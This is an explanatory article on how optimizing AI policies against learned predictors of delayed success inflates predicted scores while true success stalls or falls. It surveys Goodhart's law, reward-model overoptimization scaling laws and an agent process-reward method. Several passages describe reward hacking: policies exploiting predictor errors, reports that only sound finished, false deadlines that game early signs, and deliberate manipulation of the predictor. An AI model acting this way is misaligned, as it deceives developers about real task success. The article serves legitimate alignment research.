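# Overoptimization of Learned Predictors of Delayed Task Success

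## Why optimizing against a predictor inflates its scores

Many tasks now given to AI systems have results that arrive long after the work is done. A purchasing agent places its orders in the morning, and the business finds out weeks later whether they made money. Developers often train such an agent without waiting for the result. They fit a second model to past attempts so that it estimates the eventual result from early evidence, then train the agent to score well on the estimate. Overoptimization happens when this training goes so far that the estimated score keeps rising while the real success rate stalls or drops.

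Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated task of this kind. A language model runs the buying desk of a produce wholesaler for 90 simulated days. Each morning it reads the sales records, orders from suppliers and decides whether to buy emergency stock, at about two and a half times the wholesale price, for restaurants that would otherwise receive less than they ordered. A restaurant that goes short orders less in the following weeks without complaining, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce its volume by two-thirds. The model is graded once, after the last day, on the change in the value of the business.

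Early on, Bansal and colleagues tried to train without waiting for the quarter's outcome. They isolated one decision, how many onions to reorder when the shelf was empty, and scored each morning's order by a local profit margin. Training reliably raised that score, but the value of the business fell over the full 90 days, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. The score left out everything onions share with the rest of the warehouse, including supplier trucks with minimum orders, a common pool of cash, and a loading dock that in early prototypes turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter. The score was a margin calculation rather than a trained model, but it was used in training for the same purpose as a learned predictor, to substitute for an outcome that had not happened yet.

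### The parts of the set-up

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes language agents with the standard formal loop, in which the agent observes a state, chooses an action, and reaches a new state at each step. The *policy* is the system under training, treated as a rule that picks an action or an answer in each situation. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task. Reward comes only when the rollout ends or, in harder cases, some time later. This late, real result is the *delayed outcome*.

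Waiting for the final result takes too long, since a policy that needs thousands of rollouts cannot spend a quarter on each. Learning from it is also slow, because one number at the end covers hundreds of decisions, and a weak policy may fail every time, which leaves nothing to compare. When Bansal and colleagues later trained on full results, they ran continuations in groups of four from the same starting morning and marked whether each one beat a reference profit. In 8 of 16 groups all four got the same mark, so those groups contributed nothing to learning. *Select-to-Act* (2026), on agents that follow language instructions, uses a common workaround. It trains a small network on recorded steps to predict the reward, and the predictions supply a signal at every step.

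A *predictor* is a model trained on past attempts to estimate the delayed outcome from earlier information. It takes several forms. A *reward model* predicts the verdict that a person or another judge would give on an answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of an attempt, and developers train many of these to estimate the chance of eventual success. A *critic*, or value function, predicts future reward from a given situation, and training uses it to assign credit to individual actions. An *index of early signs* combines early measurements, such as a customer's first few weeks of orders, into an estimate of a later outcome, such as a year's revenue.

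Every attempt therefore has a *predicted score*, which comes from the predictor, and a *true score*, which comes from the real outcome or the best available stand-in for it. The *gap* is the predicted score minus the true score. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the process pushes the policy toward a high predicted score. Training steps are one measure of it. The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*, which requires no training. The policy makes n attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted score, so a larger n means more pressure.

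Researchers also measure pressure by the *KL divergence* of the optimized policy from the starting policy, which measures how much their probability distributions differ, in units called nats. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the exact formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1000.

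### When the predictor's errors are plain noise

Suppose the true quality X of a policy's attempts is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor reports $\hat X = X + Z$, where the error Z is independent of X and has the same distribution. Averaged over all attempts, the error is zero.

If we pick the attempt with the highest predicted score out of 16, its predicted score averages about 2.50 and its true score 1.25. With 1,000 attempts, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The average true gain is always half the predicted gain, because an attempt reaches the top partly by being good and partly by getting a lucky error, and here quality and error vary by the same amount.

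Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If X and Z are independent and normal, the expected true score of an attempt with predicted score $\hat x$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = E[X] + \left(\hat x - E[X] - E[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real. For jointly normal variables, the best guess of one given the other is linear, with slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the observed one. The covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), because Z is independent of X, and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z). A better predictor raises the share: cutting the error variance to 0.25 raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, and best-of-16 then gives a predicted score of 1.97 and a true score of 1.58.

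The slope of that line is positive whatever the variances, so in this model the true score never falls as optimization pressure increases, though it may rise very little. The gap still grows, from 1.25 at n = 16 to 2.29 at n = 1000. Gao and colleagues measured true scores that rose and then fell, and concluded that noise of this kind could not be the whole explanation.

Decision analysts call the same effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). An analyst estimates the value of several options, and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates are unbiased with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The client's expected disappointment is therefore 0.85, and it rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

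The result requires only that the estimates be unbiased, not that they follow a bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this in two steps by comparing the option the client picks with the option that is truly best. First, the best option is worth at least as much as the pick, so the client's disappointment (the pick's estimate minus its true value) is at least the pick's estimate minus the best option's true value. Second, the pick has the highest estimate, so that difference is at least the best option's own estimate minus its true value. This is the best option's estimation error, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment is zero or more.

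How large it gets depends on how much the options really differ. If three options lie one standard error apart, the expected disappointment drops to 0.54. The original article had 0.22 there; Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced the figure to a faulty simulation and published a new set, all of it showing a curse that fades more slowly than they had first thought. Errors common to all the options matter less, because they lift every estimate together and leave the ranking alone. (Errors common to several predictors are another matter, and a bad one for anybody who hopes to average them away.)

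Smith and Winkler's remedy is to blend each estimate with a prior expectation. In the noise example, this means halving every predicted score, which removes the gap completely. It does not lead to a better choice, because the same attempt still has the highest score.

### When the predictor overrates one rare kind of attempt

A different kind of error makes the problem much worse. Suppose a policy's ordinary attempts have true chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the predictor scores each of them exactly right. One attempt in 1,000 is of another kind. The predictor scores these attempts at 0.99, but they succeed only 5% of the time. An example is a report that announces a finished job in the phrases that reports of finished jobs tend to contain.

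Whenever one of these attempts turns up among the n candidates, it wins, since no ordinary attempt scores above 0.9. The chance that at least one turns up is $1 - 0.999^n$. When none does, the best of n ordinary attempts averages $0.9\,n/(n+1)$. The rest is arithmetic:

| Attempts compared (n) | Predicted score of the winner | True success of the winner | Winners of the overrated kind |
|---|---|---|---|
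| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| 1000 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 63% |

True success peaks at about 0.85 near n = 32 and then declines, slowly at first. At n = 1000, the selected attempt does worse than a single attempt drawn at random, although its predicted score is the highest in the table. With n large enough, the predicted score would settle at 0.99 and true success at 0.05.

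An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. The predictor's average error over the policy's normal attempts is 0.00094, under a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who checked 1,000 random attempts against their real outcomes would expect to find one of the overrated kind and would quite likely attribute it to bad luck. Among 1,000 winners at n = 1000, about 630 would be of that kind, and nearly all of those would be failures. The predictor looks almost perfect on the random attempts and useless on the winners because optimization changes which situations occur. So it matters which attempts the real outcomes come from, and whether they arrive in time to act on them.

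Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They study *regret*, the shortfall of the trained policy against the best possible policy. A reward model can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch. They find that the main source of this mismatch is the shift in the distribution of situations during optimization. A sufficiently low expected error does ensure low worst-case regret, but no fixed level of error is low enough for every data distribution. A test error of 1%, for example, is therefore not enough on its own to ensure low regret.

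The two worked examples differ in the shape of the errors, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes that difference mathematically. Its model is again a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the harm is weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes. The measure and the goal then become *negatively* correlated among the top values of the measure, so a higher score in that range tends to mean a worse outcome. A developer rarely knows which kind of tail a predictor's errors have, because the extreme errors that would reveal it seldom appear in the data.

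### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People usually quote it as a warning that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that this warning does not distinguish.

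The noise example is a case of *regressional* Goodhart. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can account for it. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it cannot be avoided. Both can be true, because a Bayesian correction removes the expected overestimate but some of the selection is still wasted on noise.

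In *extremal* Goodhart, selection favors rare attempts that the predictor overrates because they lie where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The learned relationship may have been an approximation that was good enough over the range of the data, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. Or the actual relationship may change beyond that range, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than any in that data. They suspect that extremal effects are the main reason true scores fell in their experiments.

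*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, not just selection. When two quantities are correlated only because a third causes both, forcing one up does not raise the other. For example, customers who answer an agent's messages quickly may also tend to renew their contracts, because satisfied customers do both. An agent that learns to provoke quick replies, for instance with false deadlines, then improves this early sign but leaves renewals unchanged or lowers them. Best-of-n over recorded attempts cannot cause this by itself, but a policy that acts on people can. This is a reason to worry more about training than about selection when the predictor relies on early signs.

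In *adversarial* Goodhart, another party exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In AI training, the policy itself could be that party and deliberately manipulate the predictor. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for stronger models.

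Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four kinds often occur together. A falling true score alone is not enough to tell which of them is causing the fall.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in a predictor do not always do harm under *policy gradient*, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and lowers the rest. In the paper's simplified model, the push on each answer is its current probability multiplied by how far its score is above that average. Whether an error matters therefore depends on the starting policy as well as on the size of the error.

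An error in a poor answer's score is harmless if the score is still below the policy's average, because training then generally doesn't make the answer more likely. An error on an answer that the starting policy almost never gives is also harmless, because training barely changes its probability.

That second finding is compatible with the table above, where a fault in one attempt per thousand ruins the result. The proof covers a fixed length of training, and the fault must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. Best-of-n also works differently, since it takes the top-scoring attempt however improbable it was. Even with best-of-n, the rare fault does almost no harm at n = 16. A fault's rarity therefore protects against moderate optimization pressure but can't be relied on when the pressure is stronger.

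Surprisingly, some predictor errors help. Shang and colleagues consider a task with one best answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8, and other answers worth −1. If the starting policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%, the average reward is −0.62. The push on each answer is its probability times the margin by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.01 × 1.62, about 0.016, for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42, about 0.28, for the mediocre one, which is about 17 times stronger. If the best answer starts out rare enough, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer and stalls there. If the predictor instead wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer is above average, and the policy moves straight to it. They prove that, when the best answer has starting probability p, learning takes time at least of order $p^{-14/13}$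 with the accurate reward and at most of order $1/p$ with the wrong one. The exponents are close, but the difference in time grows without limit as p shrinks.

Through the same mechanism, a bad answer with a middling score can delay the policy's progress for a long time, even though its score is too low for the policy to settle on it in the end.

These theorems assume a very simple policy, exact gradients and a single question, so Shang and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easy one with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When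 the model initially met each constraint about equally often, either reward tended to work. This pattern didn't always hold. In some lopsided cases, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Shang and colleagues also drew a practical test from the theory. The usual check on a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which it scores the preferred answer above the rejected ones. Their variant does not penalize mistakes on answers that score below the policy's average. They compared 13 reward models by the improvement each one produced in training, as measured by a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. The variant usually predicted the improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

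## An artificial judge that makes the gap measurable

Measuring the gap requires two scores for every attempt, the predicted one and the true one, and the true score is harder to get. For a chatbot's answers, the true score is what people think of them. Tracking it as optimization pressure rises would take human judgments at dozens of settings, and many at each, because neighbouring settings differ only slightly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work on instruction-following and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold-standard model* can score each answer immediately, however many the researchers generate.

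The rest of the set-up was standard. The starting policy was a GPT-3 model that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers, and the gold-standard model labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained predictors of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each predictor, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold-standard score throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold-standard scores to have a variance of 1. The gold-standard scores affect training only through the labels, which are set before optimization begins, and are used after that only for measurement.

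Under both methods, the average true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the predicted score kept rising. Single questions did not always follow this pattern. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter predictor, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a predicted score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a predicted score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a predicted score of 0.95 and a true score of 0.55. The gold-standard model therefore rated the pothole definition above the correct answer, "A sponge". Its scores count as true only because the experimenters chose to treat them that way.

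### Two curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to the true score for each method. They wrote both in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

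$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the predictor. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and β sets how quickly that climb slows.

The true score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and its value there is βd.

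Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values.

| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, the curve is flat near its peak. A developer who stopped at 16 answers would get nine-tenths of the best possible result with about a ninth of the computation, so there is little reason to look for the exact peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = 1, where d is 2.72, the KL divergence is 7.4 nats and the true score is 1.36. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down near d = 0 because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without that flaw, but these extrapolated worse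 or needed an extra constant.

The KL column comes from the formula log n − (n−1)/n. If we rank all the policy's possible answers by predicted score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, a random answer's rank u is uniformly distributed. The best of n answers has rank u with density $n u^{n-1}$, so selection makes an answer of that rank $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor for the selected answer, log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives the formula.

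The formula for best-of-n divergence assumes that the policy never produces the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which the literature commonly treats as exact, is in general only an upper bound. If a policy has two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 4 nats at n = 147. The formula is close for long free-text answers, which rarely repeat, but it could be badly off for an agent that picks from a short list of actions.

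Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the true scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the predicted score, which rose roughly in proportion to d, and their fits were too low at large distances. This is a problem for developers without a gold-standard model, because they can see only the predicted score, which shows no sign of the peak in the true score.

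KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods. In best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to raise the true score and to degrade it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the predicted score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak true score.

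### Larger predictors, more labels, larger policies

Larger predictors gave higher peaks. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, the best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the predictor's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and fit the trend by varying only β. They interpreted β as the damage from answers unlike any in the training data, so a falling β would mean that larger predictors handle unfamiliar answers better. They attributed the remaining shortfall, the difference between α and the slope of the predicted score, to ordinary noise.

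More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, predictors of every size did little better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. On the held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different ones gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues expected larger predictors to need fewer labels before they improved on guessing, but found no clear sign of this. They added that other internal results contradicted this finding, so the threshold may be specific to the set-up.

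Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in this comparison. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher true score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but the true scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and true score was almost the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about today's much larger policies.

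### A penalty that worked like stopping early

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, hoping to keep the policy where the predictor is reliable. Gao and colleagues varied the size of this penalty and found that the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping the run early. At any given distance, the penalized policy had a higher predicted score but no better true score, so the gap between the two was wider. They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

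Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such a penalty can be enough. If the predictor's errors are light-tailed (very large ones are exponentially rare) and independent of true quality, then loosening the penalty raises the true score without limit in their model. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose some answers are overrated by a huge amount t. A policy can give one of these answers a fraction c/t of the time and otherwise behave normally, which raises its average predicted score by about c. As t grows, the policy needs these answers less often, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The penalty is then almost zero, and the true score may be no better than at the start.

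Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models and found little sign of them. Scores on 16,000 answers written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for strings of text that one reward model overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13.35 nats and raised the average predicted score by only 0.026. The independence condition does seem to fail in practice, as they acknowledge. That may explain how the true score in the 2022 experiments could fall without extreme errors in the predictor.

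Overoptimization also occurs in direct preference methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves instead of using a separate predictor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Runs with a loose KL limit often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, so the results support the rise and fall more than the exact formula. One of the methods, IPO, showed little or no fall at the largest model size.

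Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that do not fully determine the policy. Suppose the data contain two answers and two contradictory labels, one favoring each answer. A policy that chooses the two answers equally often fits the data perfectly, but so does one that nearly always gives a third answer that appears in no comparison.

### Why the true score turns downward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of the turn. It uses small environments, such as grids that an agent walks across, with finitely many situations and actions. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so a reward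 function can be drawn as an arrow whose coordinates are the weights. Moving a policy along the arrow raises its reward fastest, and moving it at more than 90° to the arrow lowers its reward.

The predicted reward and the true reward each have an arrow, and training pushes the policy along the predicted one. As long as the policy is inside the solid and the arrows are less than 90° apart, the true score rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face, for instance because the frequency of some action has dropped to zero and cannot go lower. The policy then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the predicted score, and that direction may lead away from the true arrow.

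Suppose both arrows have length 1 and lie 50° apart. Inside the solid, each unit of movement adds 1 to the predicted score and cos 50° = 0.64 to the true score. Suppose the policy hits a face after 3 units, and the predicted arrow is 30° off the perpendicular to that face. Sliding then runs at 60° to the predicted arrow and, if the true arrow leans to the other side of the perpendicular, at 110° to the true one. Each unit of sliding adds 0.5 to the predicted score and takes 0.34 off the true score. After 4 units of sliding, the predicted score has risen from 3 to 5, and the true score has fallen from 1.93 to 0.56. If the arrows were 20° apart instead, sliding would run at 80° to the true arrow, and the true score would continue to rise slowly.

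In general, the true score can start to fall only if the angle between the two arrows is larger than the angle between the predicted arrow and the perpendicular to the face. That second angle shrinks as the policy moves from one face to the next, so more optimization makes a fall more likely. The predictor is off by the same angle everywhere, and limits on what the policy can do turn that constant error into a drop in the true score, even without a rare, wildly overrated attempt.

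Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and predicted reward, and the true score dropped after its peak in 19.3% of them. Wider angles went with larger drops. A longer horizon, which gives later rewards more weight, also went with larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.07.

The geometry also yields a stopping rule. A developer who knows that the arrows are at most θ apart should stop when the gain in predicted score per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the predicted arrow. In the example, sliding gains 0.5 per unit, so training stops at the face if θ = 50°, where the threshold is 0.77, and continues if θ = 20°, where it is 0.34. Both decisions are correct. The rule prevented a drop in true reward in every run, but because it guards against the worst true reward that θ allows, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward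 on average, depending on the environment. Estimating θ also requires some evaluations of the true reward, which are scarce when the outcome is slow to arrive. These experiments had at most a few hundred situations, so whether language models follow such a path is an open question.

### How far a given number of labels can carry a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) took up that question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asking how far optimization should go given M labelled comparisons.

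Their model starts from a large stock of possible answers, each with a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p. A policy picks a relevant answer after seeing the comparisons, and it may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the scores. Its average gain in true score, Δ, then obeys

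$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits, one of which comes from the divergence budget. For any positive t, a policy K nats from the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The labels impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about the other answers, so the best estimate of each one's score is the overall average. The policy can do no better than pick the top answer among those 2pM or so, and the highest of m normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log m).

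If a developer has M = 100,000 comparisons and p is 0.01, then log(1 + 2pM) = log(2,001), or 7.6 nats. The ceiling on the gain is 3.9σ, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats cannot raise it. Best-of-n sampling reaches that budget at roughly n = 5,400. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like log(pM), which here is 6.9 nats, or n of about 2,700. Ten times as many labels would add 2.3 nats and raise the ceiling only to 4.45σ.

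These figures show how the budget scales and aren't a recipe. The parameter p describes how far labels on one prompt carry over to another, and nobody has measured it. Guessing p ten times too high raises the budget by 2.3 nats, as much as ten times the data would. The bound is also only an upper limit. To show that a policy can come near it, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a small set of answers, and the gain they can guarantee grows with log(p√(2M)) instead. In the example that is 1.5 nats, compared with 7.6 for the upper bound. The two limits on the gain come within a factor of √2 of each other only when there are far more labels.

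Aouad and colleagues then tested the prediction with their own artificial judge, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each predictor, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average true score over all values of n. For the smallest predictor, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

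But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and for the smallest predictor the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. When about a third of the labels were reversed, log M fitted that predictor marginally better. For the two larger predictors with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The data therefore clearly support slow, logarithmic growth, but support the square root less firmly. The true scores were also visibly skewed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the good fit is a little surprising for a theory that assumes normally distributed scores.

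### A flat ceiling above a falling curve

The 2026 bound rises with K and then goes flat, while the 2022 true scores rise and then fall. K in the bound is a maximum. A policy allowed 12 nats may use only 7, so raising K can never lower the best achievable gain. The 2022 curve instead follows one procedure, which keeps optimizing against the predictor until it has used every nat, and it stays well below the bound. With the illustrative constants from the table and σ = 1, the true score at 4 nats is 1.0, while the divergence limit alone would allow 2.83.

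The predictor in the 2026 proof also differs from an ordinary trained network in how it scores unfamiliar answers. It gives the average score to any answer the labels don't cover, and its best estimate given the labels to every other answer. Its predicted scores are therefore correct on average even after selection, and optimizing against it leads to a plateau. This is Smith and Winkler's remedy again, but here it can change which answer wins, because only some answers have labels. An ordinary trained network instead extrapolates to unfamiliar answers, and optimization finds the ones it scores too high.

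Aouad and colleagues fitted the peak of each curve and left out the falling part. They also needed the gold-standard model to find the peak.

### From instant verdicts to late ones

A developer whose outcomes take a quarter to arrive cannot find the peak that way, because the business will have been using one of the settings for months by the time the true scores for n = 16, 147 and 1,000 come in. The fitted curves could help if α and β carried over from one task to another, but both laws come from experiments on language models answering written prompts, and Gao and colleagues called for tests elsewhere.

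Labels are also scarcer. If each comparison uses a new pair of attempts, 2,000 comparisons take 4,000 finished attempts, and both attempts in a pair have to start from the same situation. Real businesses can rarely repeat a quarter from the same starting point. Even a simulator doesn't guarantee useful comparisons, as the tied groups in Bansal and colleagues' wholesaler experiments showed.

The artificial judge also leaves out part of what makes delayed outcomes hard, because it scores text directly and nothing happens between the text and the score. There is no customer for a false deadline to hurry, so the experiments cannot show what happens when a policy pushes people towards the early signs of success. The causal kind of Goodhart effect can still arise within the text. If informative answers tend to be long, a predictor may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer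 answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expected such an effect to look much like ordinary noise in their results, so their curves would not distinguish it. In the 2022 experiments, the judge and the predictors were also all built on GPT-3's architecture. If they share an error, the measured gap doesn't include it. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer, and they note that a mismatch between the labels and what people want would add overoptimization that their set-up can't detect.

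The limit set by the number of labels, M, also applies when outcomes are delayed, at least in the simplified model, because the proof does not depend on time. Optimization can add nats every hour, but M grows only as fast as results come in, and the useful budget grows with the logarithm of M. For a business that collects 1,000 comparisons a quarter, the second quarter adds about 0.69 nats to that budget and the eleventh adds about 0.10. This calculation assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing which ones score well, so it does not cover a developer who uses each new batch of labels on the answers that the current policy has come to favour.

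## A household-task agent trained against predicted task completion

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a policy against predictions of eventual success in ALFWorld, a text-only game of household chores. A task might be to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" and reads what it finds there. It has 30 moves, and whether an early move is good depends on what follows. The agent learns whether it succeeded only when the game ends, whereas the artificial judge scored each answer as soon as the policy had written it.

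Choudhury calls the method AgentPRM, for agent process reward model. The policy and the predictor are small language models, both 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The predictor is trained on real outcomes and then provides the policy's only reward. A developer would want this arrangement if the outcomes took months.

### One round of the loop

Training starts from a policy that has already learned from example games and wins 64.9% of the test games. In each round, that policy first plays 10,000 rollouts on the training games. For every situation s and action a that came up, the program gathers the set G(s, a) of all rollouts that passed through that pair and averages their final results:

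$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)} \gamma^{m_\tau} z_\tau$$

Here z is 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed, m is the number of moves the rollout took after this one, and γ is a discount factor that makes a slow success count slightly less than a quick one. If five rollouts open the same drawer after the same history and three of them finish the task, the target for opening that drawer is 0.6 before discounting.

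Next comes the predictor. Its loss on a pair with target $\hat Q$ is

$$-\hat Q \log Q - (1-\hat Q)\log(1-Q),$$

and the slope of this loss in Q is $(Q-\hat Q)/(Q(1-Q))$, which is zero exactly when the prediction equals the target. When similar situations carry different targets, the predictor settles near their average.

The predictor needs to do a lot of this averaging itself, because few situations have many rollouts behind them. A situation is the whole history of the game so far, so two rollouts share one only if they have been identical up to that point. If two attempts at a game make the same move 80% of the time, about 11% of pairs still match after ten moves. Spreading 10,000 rollouts evenly over the 3,257 training games would give only about three per game. Late in a game, the typical target is therefore probably based on a single win or loss.

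In the last stage the policy trains against the predictor, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that played the rollouts:

$$\max_\pi\ E_{s\sim D,\ a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

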